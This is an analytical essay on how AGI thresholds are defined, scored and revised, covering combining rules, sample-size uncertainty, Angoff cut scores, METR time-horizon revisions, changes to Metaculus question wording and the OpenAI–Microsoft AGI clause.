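The points come from many small gates. A system gets two points for science if it earns the top mark in US Advanced Placement exams in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology, and one point if it does so in only one. For induction, it solves pattern puzzles from two private sets, once with pictures and once with descriptions in words. It gets one point if its average result reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. To test long-term memory, an examiner might give the system a 3,000-word story and ask about the plot in a new session, after 48 hours'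 worth of other experiences.

With these small gates, a slight improvement can make the total score jump. A model earns four points if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30%. A successor that cut the rate to 6% would gain none of the four points, while a further cut to 4.9% would earn them all.

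Graders may use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of examples and benchmarks, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different estimates. This flexibility makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two honest graders could disagree about whether a system has 100 points.

### Do human abilities fit a machine?

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. Scores on reasoning puzzles predict people's other mental abilities well, but they may not do so for machines. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that is very rare in people.

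Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the human correlations may not hold for AI. They give every domain the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. But equal weights are also a choice, and under their scheme moving a virtual mouse quickly earns one point, the same as planning. Leaving out speed would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%, while leaving out the three memory domains would raise it to 70%. The researchers agree that other weights could be reasonable.

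They also cite two 2024 studies that found many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computation used to train them. This suggests that larger models tend to be better at most things. It doesn't show that a machine's abilities fall into the same ten groups as a person's, which would require a factor analysis of machines.

Some of the tests have no real human equivalent. Three points are for producing images and short videos, and nobody can make a video without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues defend these tasks as a proxy for turning abstract ideas into pictures. The top of the scale is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile, which about nine in ten people would miss. The researchers say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, so most graduates would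 fall short.

Another dispute is whether workarounds should count. A model without long-term memory can keep weeks of conversation in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and rule out external tools such as web search in the memory tests. This makes sense for measuring the model alone, but an employer won't care whether an agent keeps last month's instructions in its weights or in a file, provided it follows them. The researchers reply that long contexts are expensive to run and break down over days or weeks of work. An employer can check that claim about performance by testing the whole system for a month.

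### Ninety percent with no memory

Khoja (a co-author of the definition) and Hiscott reviewed the points GPT-5 had missed and thought ordinary research and engineering could probably recover nearly all of them. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they expected to need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. If they are right, developers could build a system that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory.

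Its overall score would depend on the rule for combining the domains. The last column shows how much changes if its memory improves slightly.

| Rule | Memory at 0% | Memory at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 91% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 79% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |
| Conjunctive rule, at least 80% in every domain | Fails | Fails |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets a high score in one area compensate for a low score in another. They warn that the mean can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each area alongside the total.

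The geometric mean lets strengths compensate for a serious weakness unless the weakness is total. It falls to 0% when memory is at 0%, but a system that remembers only a tenth of what it should gets 79%. The minimum doesn't allow this compensation. Requiring a minimum of 80% is the same as a conjunctive rule with a threshold of 80% in every domain, although a conjunctive rule can also set different thresholds for different domains, such as memory and music.

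Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. He uses a family of averages that includes most of the rules in the table. If *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the domain scores, then

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ( (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n* )<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

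With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower *p* is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati doesn't choose a single value. His coherence score is the average of *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

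½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> *M*<sub>*p*</sub> d*p*.

The system with nine perfect domains and no memory would have a coherence score of about 36%. At 10% memory, it would have about 77%.

Fourati then rescored the two models. He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point above the published total.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
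| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because the model scored zero on memory storage. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. If he had replaced them with 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. The coherence score depends less on this choice, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

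Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with benchmark results. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different units, and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different average.

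As with any strict rule, someone also has to decide at what level to stop applying his measure. Each domain score is itself a total, so strengths in some parts of a domain can make up for weaknesses in others. GPT-5 gets 6 of 10 points for hearing and speech, although it got none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati combines the parts of that domain with a geometric mean, the score falls from 60% to nearly zero. If the rule were applied at every level, a person with no sense of rhythm would get a general intelligence score of zero.

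Of the two papers that build on the psychometric score, Chojecki's calls it "non-compensatory in spirit", while Fourati's says that it lets strengths hide weaknesses. Chojecki's description is right at the AGI threshold of 100%, which a system can reach only with a full score in every domain. Using the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum therefore makes no difference to whether a system qualifies as an AGI. Fourati's objection applies to every score below 100%.

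Some people use lower thresholds. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model that scored above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that failed the hallucination tests and passed everything else would score 96%, so it could meet the forecast's threshold while regularly inventing facts.

The arithmetic mean is a reasonable way to track progress because it rises with improvement in any domain. For deciding whether a system is AGI, it is better to require a moderate minimum score on each ability, at least for abilities that nearly every job needs, such as remembering what happened yesterday.

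### How many tasks does a threshold need?

All these rules treat the scores as exact, but a test samples only some of the tasks a system might face. Suppose a gate requires 90%, and a system completes 184 of 200 tasks, or 92%. If the tasks are a random sample of the work, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side of the score, from 88% to 96%. The system may well be able to do 90% of such work, but this result isn't enough to establish that. If the system still scored 92% on a larger test, evaluators would need about 700 tasks to raise the lower end of the interval to 90%.

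A developer should plan for even more tasks. A system with a true success rate of 92% will score below 92% in about half of all tests, so 700 tasks would give it only an even chance of a conclusive pass. A 90% chance would require nearly 2,000 tasks.

Many gates use only the observed score, not the interval around it. A system with a true success rate of 88% then has about a 22% chance of passing a 90% gate with 200 tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the gate's purpose. A buyer who would pay a large sum on a pass could require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability could instead treat the gate as passed unless the upper end is below the threshold.

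Small samples make these intervals very wide. On the AAI scale, evaluators judge each family of tasks separately, and Chojecki allows a family to have as few as five tasks. If each task is pass or fail, a system that completes all five has a 95% interval from 48% to 100%. If a family's threshold is 80%, a system with a true success rate of 70% has a 53% chance of completing at least four of five tasks and getting credit for the whole family.

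Chojecki argues that a minimum size gives each family enough data for reliable intervals, but five tasks are too few. He recommends the bootstrap, in which evaluators repeatedly draw random samples from their existing results and see how much the average varies. If a system passes all five tasks, every sample consists of passes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and shows no uncertainty, even though five tasks are weak evidence. Chojecki's tasks can give marks between 0 and 1, which carry more information than a pass or a fail, and evaluators can run each task several times. But repeating the same five tasks reveals little about how the system would do on other tasks.

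METR's suite also has too few long tasks, with only five that take people 16 hours or more. If a model completes three of them, its success rate is 60%, with an interval from about 15% to 95%. METR's time horizons also draw on the shorter tasks, which makes them more precise, but only if success declines with task length as the fitted curve assumes.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the error either. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 (listed range about 159 to 166), and GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April (about 159 to 165). A gate at 162 would pass the first model and fail the second, although their ranges almost entirely overlap.

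### Passing nine gates at once

A conjunctive rule requires a system to pass every gate, so the uncertainty at each gate compounds. "Baby AGI" on the AAI scale has thresholds on nine required axes. Suppose a system is good enough on all of them, but measurement error gives it only a 90% chance of passing each gate. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all nine is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, so a qualified system would miss the label about 61% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing all nine, it would need about a 98.8% chance at each gate.

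The errors probably aren't fully independent, since the same slow server or badly worded instructions could lower several scores at once. Overlap between errors would raise the chance of passing every gate, to as much as 90% if they always occurred together.

Measurement error affects averages much less. If each of nine axis scores has an independent standard error of 0.03, the standard error of their mean is only 0.01, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But measurement error tends to lower the minimum. If a system's true score is 0.80 on every axis, the lowest of its nine measured scores will typically be about 0.76. Adding more axes tends to lower the measured minimum further, even if the system is equally good on all of them.

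In return, a conjunctive rule protects better against undeserved passes. A system that is slightly too weak on two axes, with a 22% chance of getting lucky on each, has only about a 5% chance of getting lucky on both. To get this protection without rejecting good systems, a designer has to test each axis with many more tasks than an average would need. Chojecki tells evaluators to check the confidence interval for κ, the rate of self-improvement, before they assign a level, but gives no such instruction for the axis scores. Two auditors with the same data could therefore assign different levels if one used the measured scores and the other used the lower ends of the intervals.

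### Where cut scores come from

More tasks make a score more precise, but they don't show where the threshold should be. Schools and licensing boards also have to set thresholds, which they call cut scores. They often use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971.

A panel of experienced practitioners first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough to qualify. Each panellist then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score they expect from the borderline candidate, and the average across the panel becomes the cut score. Suppose an accounting test has four tasks. One panellist estimates 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, which add up to 2.8 tasks out of 4, or 70%. Another estimates 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which add up to 3.2 tasks, or 80%. The cut score is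 the average of the two, 75%. Real panels are larger, and they often discuss their estimates, see how real candidates did and revise their answers.

The result is still a judgement, and a different panel might choose 72% or 78%. But the method ties the number to a description of adequate performance and adjusts it for difficulty. If an examiner replaces an easy task with a hard one, the estimates fall and the cut score falls with them, whereas a fixed 80% cut score would make the new test harder to pass.

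The method could work for a gate that compares machines with accountants, because panellists have trained and supervised borderline accountants. For "baby AGI" they would have to imagine a borderline case of something that has no agreed definition. Even with accountants, the panel's description of a barely competent person might not fit a machine with the same score. A person who scores 75% usually gets the easy tasks right and some of the hard ones wrong, but a machine that scores 75% might miss the easy ones.

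Another approach is to test people whose competence is already known and choose the score that best separates those who can do the job from those who can't. This requires no guesses about probabilities, but someone must first use another method to decide who is competent.

Some thresholds in *A Definition of AGI* come from measuring people, such as 86% on a test of deduction and a word error rate of 5.83% for transcribing clear speech. Others are round numbers, such as 80% on each of five visual tests. Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9% on a subset of one of these, the spatial reasoning test SPACE, so a system might pass even though it is clearly worse than the average person. Chojecki presents the AAI thresholds as defaults that particular fields may tighten, and reports no panel or human data to support them.

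### Second attempts and Goodhart's law

Developers rarely test a system only once. The system with a true rate of 88% had a 22% chance of passing a 90% gate by luck. With five attempts on fresh sets of 200 tasks, its chance of passing at least once is about 72%. A company that tries five versions of a prompt and publishes the best result has the same advantage, even if it doesn't count the other runs as failed attempts. Repeated attempts also weaken a conjunctive rule. A system with a 39% chance of passing nine gates together has a 77% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

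An evaluator can correct for this only if they know how many attempts there were. One remedy is to register each attempt before it starts and require stronger evidence as attempts accumulate. Another is to choose the best version on one set of tasks, then test it once on a new set and count only that result.

Training on the test can raise a score much more than luck can. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data very similar or identical to the tests. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use different questions of the same kind.

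The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Once a contract pays for a score of 90%, developers look for the easiest way to reach it, which may add little to the ability the score is meant to measure.

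The hallucination test shows how this could happen without cheating. A model that declined every question in SimpleQA would have a hallucination rate of 0%, within the 5% limit. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, so a careful grader could still refuse the four points, but an automatic gate would award them. Adding a second condition, such as a minimum share of correct answers, would fix this, but each added condition is another target and another chance for measurement error to fail a good system.

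The rule for combining scores also affects what developers work on. Under the arithmetic mean, a point for musical judgement counts as much as a point for memory, so a company that wants a higher total will begin with whichever is easier to improve. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% would add only three points to its arithmetic mean, but it would lift its geometric mean from zero to about 54%. A company judged by the geometric mean would therefore work on memory first. It would also have a strong incentive to find the smallest improvement in memory that an examiner would score above zero.

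## What happens when thresholds move or differ between fields?

According to Chojecki, particular fields "may tighten thresholds over time". This makes sense once developers have learned to reach 0.70, because a stricter threshold again separates good systems from ordinary ones. But he doesn't say who in a field may tighten a threshold, how often or by how much, or whether a system that already has a label keeps it.

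### Four ways to lose a label

Suppose a system has a raw score of 70 on some axis, the anchors are 40 and 80, and the threshold is 0.70. The rescaled score is 30/40, or 0.75, so the system passes. Evaluators could take the label away in four ways without any change to the system.

They could raise the threshold to 0.80. This is the easiest change to notice, because anyone can compare the old number with the new one.

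A system can lose the label while the threshold stays at 0.70, because the anchors can change. If experts improve and the upper anchor rises to 90, the system's score becomes 30/50, or 0.60, and it fails. A buyer who checks only the threshold won't notice the change. The experts may even have improved because they now use the system.

If evaluators switch to harder tasks and the system's raw score drops to 60, its rescaled score with the old anchors is 0.50. But the people and the baseline agent who set the anchors would score lower on the new tasks too. If they now score 70 and 30, the system's rescaled score is (60 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 0.75 again. Evaluators who replace the tasks therefore have to measure the anchors again, which is expensive when a team of experts sets the upper anchor.

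Finally, evaluators could change the scoring rule, for example by requiring success in two attempts out of two. If the system has a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its raw score falls to 49 and its rescaled score to 0.23. If the evaluators apply the same rule to the anchors, the experts' score falls from 80 to 64 and the baseline's from 40 to 16. The system's rescaled score is then (49 − 16)/(64 − 16), or 0.69, so it narrowly fails even when everyone is scored by the same rule.

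Chojecki tells evaluators to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a "leaderboard period". He doesn't say how long a period lasts or what happens to existing labels when it ends. His paper also describes two upper anchors. The upper anchor is usually a team of experts, but where he aligns his scale with the psychometric definition of AGI, it is a well-educated adult between the median and the 75th percentile. If that adult scores 65, a system with a raw score of 70 gets the full 1 instead of the 0.75 it gets with the expert anchor. An evaluator could change a system's score by switching anchors and cite the same paper for either choice.

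### One label in software and law

If each field raises its thresholds separately, the same label can mean different things in different fields. Suppose programmers raise the planning threshold for "baby AGI" from 0.70 to 0.80 because software agents have improved, while lawyers leave theirs at 0.70. A legal AI that scores 0.72 gets the label, and a software agent that scores 0.78 doesn't. Someone who sees only the labels would conclude that the legal AI plans better.

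The scores might not support the opposite conclusion either. Each field has its own tasks and experts, so 0.72 in law and 0.78 in software are measured against different standards.

Fields can still have good reasons to set different thresholds. An automatic test may catch a bad piece of code within seconds, while a missed filing deadline can lose a case, so lawyers might well want the stricter threshold. But "baby AGI" is supposed to describe a general system, and Chojecki's rule doesn't settle which threshold applies to a system that works in both fields. If the stricter one applies, programmers can remove the label by tightening their own threshold, even though the system's legal work hasn't changed. If each field applies its own, the same system can be a baby AGI in one field but not in the other.

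Chojecki already gives software its own weights. For agents without a body, he drops embodiment and raises the weights of planning, memory and tool economy from 1 to 1.25 each. He describes this as sharing out embodiment's weight of 0.5, but the three increases add up to 0.75. A system that scores 0.5 on those three axes and 0.9 on the other six has an index of about 0.75 if evaluators only leave out embodiment, and 0.73 with the software weights. The small difference doesn't affect the level, but two companies could each publish a different "AAI-Index" for the same product.

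### How METR revised its time horizons

METR's time horizons show how such changes happen in practice, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and its calculation in March.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, so the same model would have failed a five-hour threshold in December and passed it in January. The new estimate was also more precise, with the upper end of its confidence interval at 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times. One weakness is that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

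The March change corrected a mistake in how METR's software fits each model's success curve. The software should choose the time horizon and steepness that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March, it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the steepness, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, affected earlier models less, and generally raised the 80% horizons.

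Deleting one term from a formula made a threshold at 50% success harder to pass and a threshold at 80% easier to pass.

METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would affect the results. Claude Opus 4.6's results were the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| How METR calculates it | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
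| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | About 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The third row is strange because the model gets a lower score despite doing better in that calculation than in reality. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by being shallow, which pushes the 50% point to the right. Without the failures, the curve can be steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours. A developer could therefore fail a gate set on the 50% horizon by fixing careless errors.

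Most of the difference in the last row comes from a few public research tasks on which the model has to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 does well at such tasks in general. Training on the public tasks could also explain a difference like this, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

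So Opus 4.6 would pass an eight-hour threshold measured on all tasks but fail one measured only on the private tasks. Either rule would have been defensible if chosen in advance, but choosing between them after seeing the results is much less defensible.

Correcting a mistake differs from raising a standard. Someone who used the faulty formula never meant to require a shallow curve, so the correction should apply to every model, old and new. If a company has already paid a bonus for passing, the agreement has to specify whether a corrected score entitles the company to get the money back.

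Replacing a whole test can move a score much further. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, while the same model scored 30.2% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If a threshold were defined as "80% on ARC-AGI" without a version number, whether the model met it would depend on which version was used.

### Conditions written in 2020

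Forecasters try to avoid these problems by fixing the conditions before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus opened two questions about general AI in 2020, one in January and one in August. Each sets four conditions that a single unified system must meet, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialist programs.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
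| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | An average of at least 90% on a set of exam questions covering many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
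| Acting in a world | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

People have given these conditions a more modest label while leaving them much the same. An older copy of the January question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has no "weakly" in its title and calls its target AGI. A journalist quoting the forecast would have reported a date for AGI under the old title and a date for something less under the new one.

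The August question changed in the opposite way. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy from February 2026, requires only an average of 90% on the exams. The earlier wording, which survives in Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject. Dropping that minimum turned a conjunctive rule into a compensatory one, although the 90% stayed the same. A system that scored 94% in 56 of the 57 subjects and 50% in the other, professional law, would average 93%, so it would fail the old condition and pass the new one.

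### Have machines met the conditions?

It is hard to say which conditions AI systems have met, more because of the tests than the systems. Leading language models have averaged above 90% on the exam questions for some time, but the other conditions are harder to check.

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver medal, so judges now have to decide what kind of performance would have won it. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the silver-medal condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can keep looking for a weakness by adapting their questions to the candidate, which a written exam can't do.

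A good SAT score isn't enough either, because the older copy of the question requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't usually check this. Even with the same wording, the limit has probably become harder to meet, because models train on more of the internet, where old exam papers are easy to find.

A developer gains little by teaching a commercial language model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, so a system capable of meeting this condition might never attempt it. If the condition remains unmet, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated the ability.

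Metaculus asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and testing could take longer than development. A forecaster who believes some company already has a system able to meet all four conditions might still give a date years away. That forecast would mislead people who read it as a date for the ability itself.

### Why the forecasts moved later

The forecast dates have moved even when the conditions haven't. Some surviving copies of the questions are undated but can be ordered by the number of forecasters. The earliest here are Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Later copies come from Metaculus and from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions.

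| Question | Copy | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 1,663 forecasters | May 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,700 forecasters | October 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | 1,499 forecasters | April 2030 |
| First general AI system | 1,741 forecasters | July 2032 |
| First general AI system | 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| First general AI system | 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
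| First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |

Removing the 75% minimum can't explain why the date for the first general system moved later, because a target with fewer requirements is easier to reach. The seven-month drop between February and March 2026 probably has nothing to do with the wording, since the conditions visible in the two copies are identical.

The dates may have moved later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In the first copy in the table, they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, a 50% chance by May 2027 and a 75% chance by May 2030. It didn't arrive by the end of 2025. Someone whose beliefs were otherwise unchanged would then drop the expired 25% and find the new median at the midpoint of the remaining 75%, which is the old 62.5% point. If the probability is spread evenly between May 2027 and May 2030, that point is about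 November 2028, slightly later than the median forecast made in July 2026.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate how long a time horizon an AI would need to reach their "Automated Coder" milestone. In 2026 one of them cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, this change removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the forecast date forward by roughly six months.

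He had changed his mind about which time horizon would indicate an automated coder without loosening the definition, which still required full automation of coding and never mentioned three years. But if a contract had defined an automated coder as "a system with a three-year time horizon", the same cut would have made the requirement three times easier to meet. A number used as evidence should change when the evidence does, but a number that defines the target should stay fixed, or at least get a new name if it changes.

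### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who believe AI is close to general intelligence often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A machine passes a test that was supposed to show intelligence, and the sceptics reply that the test was never a good one.

Sceptics are sometimes right to drop a test after a machine passes it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of chess, a test that Deep Blue passed in 1997 without having general intelligence. Chess had seemed a good test because people who play it well can do many other things too. Deep Blue showed that this isn't true of machines, which nobody could have demonstrated as clearly beforehand.

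A critic can too easily call any test a poor one after a system passes it. The objection is more convincing if the critic shows what the system still can't do and explains why the test missed it. The critic should also name a better test before any system takes it.

Many apparent shifts in AGI thresholds come from mistaking a minimum requirement for sufficient proof. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* partly bases its case on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which it describes as easy for people and meant to be a low bar for machines. Passing such a test is only weak evidence of general intelligence, although failing it is strong evidence against it.

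Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally intelligent. She expects a generally intelligent system to pass the test 95% of the time and any other system to pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a failure should lower her 20% to about 3%, and a pass should raise it to about 28%. After a pass, she can still fairly say that the system probably isn't an AGI, but not that the result means nothing, because she would have treated a failure as important.

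Claude Opus 5's score of 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI therefore weakens that part of the post's argument but doesn't refute its conclusion. A sceptic who switches to ARC-AGI-3 and remains just as confident has moved the goalposts.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, makes the opposite accusation, that people loosen the definition of AGI in order to declare success. He describes four ways of doing it:

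- They define AGI by economically valuable work, which separate programs could in principle take over one job at a time without any of them being general.
- They define it by profit. Marcus remarks that by a reported $100 billion standard, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago.
- They describe what current models do and call that AGI. He accuses Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of this in October 2023.
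- They write about the consequences of AGI and never define it.

Marcus is right that a profit figure doesn't measure cognition, but his history of the definition based on work is weaker. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work in 2018. Marcus contrasts that definition with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" from February 2023 and says there has been "mission creep ever since". But OpenAI was using both definitions at once, which is confusing, and didn't adopt the economic one after 2023 to make success easier.

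Marcus says that his goalposts haven't moved since May 2023, when he defined AGI as a broad, adaptable intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" a human's. The wording is the same, but it contains no number, so what counts as "comparable" can shift while the definition stays the same, and neither Marcus nor his opponents could prove that it had.

He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests, which are easier to hold someone to. A machine should be able to watch a film or read a novel and explain the characters' motives, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Each test still needs a pass mark, because people would otherwise disagree about whether a machine that explains nine films out of ten, or cooks well in most kitchens, is competent.

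### Changing a gate fairly

The easiest remedy is a version number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results from its original and enlarged task suites separately and keeps a dated log of changes, including the March correction. An AAI label could likewise name the field and the edition, such as "level 3, law, 2026 thresholds". This is less catchy than "baby AGI", but a buyer could compare two such labels without assuming they mean the same thing.

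Evaluators should rescore old systems whenever they change a gate. If last year's best system scored 0.75 and this year's scores 0.72 on a harder test, evaluators can't tell which is better until they run last year's system on the new test. If only the scoring rule changed and evaluators kept the original answers, they can easily rescore them. New tasks require access to the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn, so evaluators would do well to run both editions of the test while the model is still available.

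When rescoring everything is impractical, evaluators can use test equating, a method that exam boards use to make scores from different editions comparable. In its simplest form, one group takes both editions. If *x* is a score on the old edition, the equivalent score *y* on the new one is

*y* = *m*<sub>new</sub> + (*s*<sub>new</sub>/*s*<sub>old</sub>)(*x* − *m*<sub>old</sub>),

where *m* is the group's average score and *s* its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

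Suppose twenty AI systems average 60 on the old battery, with a standard deviation of 10, and 50 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 12. A threshold of 80 on the old battery is two standard deviations above the average. The equivalent on the new battery is 50 + 2 × 12, or 74. Evaluators who kept the threshold at 80 would unintentionally make the standard stricter, since 80 on the new battery corresponds to 85 on the old one.

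Equating scores works only if both editions of a test measure the same ability. No formula can convert a score on ARC-AGI's puzzles into a score on ARC-AGI-3's games, because a system can be very good at one and poor at the other.

Equating also goes wrong if developers have trained on the old tasks. Suppose leaked answers had raised every system's old score by 10 points, so the true average was 50. The correct equivalent of 80 would then be 50 + 1.2 × 30, or 86. Equating with the inflated scores gives 74, which sets the new threshold 12 points too low. Evaluators can reduce this risk by equating with old tasks they have kept secret.

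Equating preserves a standard, so a field that wants a stricter one should equate first and then raise the threshold openly. If the lawyers' old threshold equates to 74 on the new battery and they set the new one at 78, everyone can see that four points of the change are a deliberate increase and the rest is an adjustment for difficulty.

Notice periods protect people who relied on the old threshold. A field could announce in January that a stricter threshold will apply from July, and let labels awarded before July remain valid under the old edition. Chojecki requires evaluators to publish the required rate of self-improvement before an audit, which gives developers some notice, but only of that number. Evaluators can announce a new threshold or scoring rule early without much risk, but if they also release the new tasks, developers will train on them during the notice period.

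A safety rule needs a shorter waiting period, or none. If evaluators discover that a dangerous system can fall below a threshold, waiting six months to lower it would leave that system outside the rule in the meantime. They could apply the new threshold immediately and give developers more time to comply with duties that don't affect the immediate danger, such as extra reporting.

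## Who decides that a gate has been passed?

Even a clear threshold needs someone to apply it. From 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and the companies repeatedly changed how they would decide.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner.

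The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the clause as ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to OpenAI's narrower description, which appears in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, Microsoft's licences excluded any AGI system and covered only earlier technology. On either reading, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's best system just as it became most valuable.

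The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in OpenAI's charter is nearly identical but says "systems". Hundreds of specialized programs, each better than people at a different job such as bookkeeping or legal research, might therefore satisfy the charter together, though none of them would satisfy the contract.

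OpenAI's definition of AGI came with no test, so the decision fell to the six members of its nonprofit board. Anyone can check whether and when a board voted. But the directors could choose how far, if at all, to compare the system with human workers. OpenAI also stood to gain if the board decided that the system was AGI, because it could then sell the system without sharing it with Microsoft.

### A threshold of $100 billion

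A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes The Information's December 2024 description of the documents.

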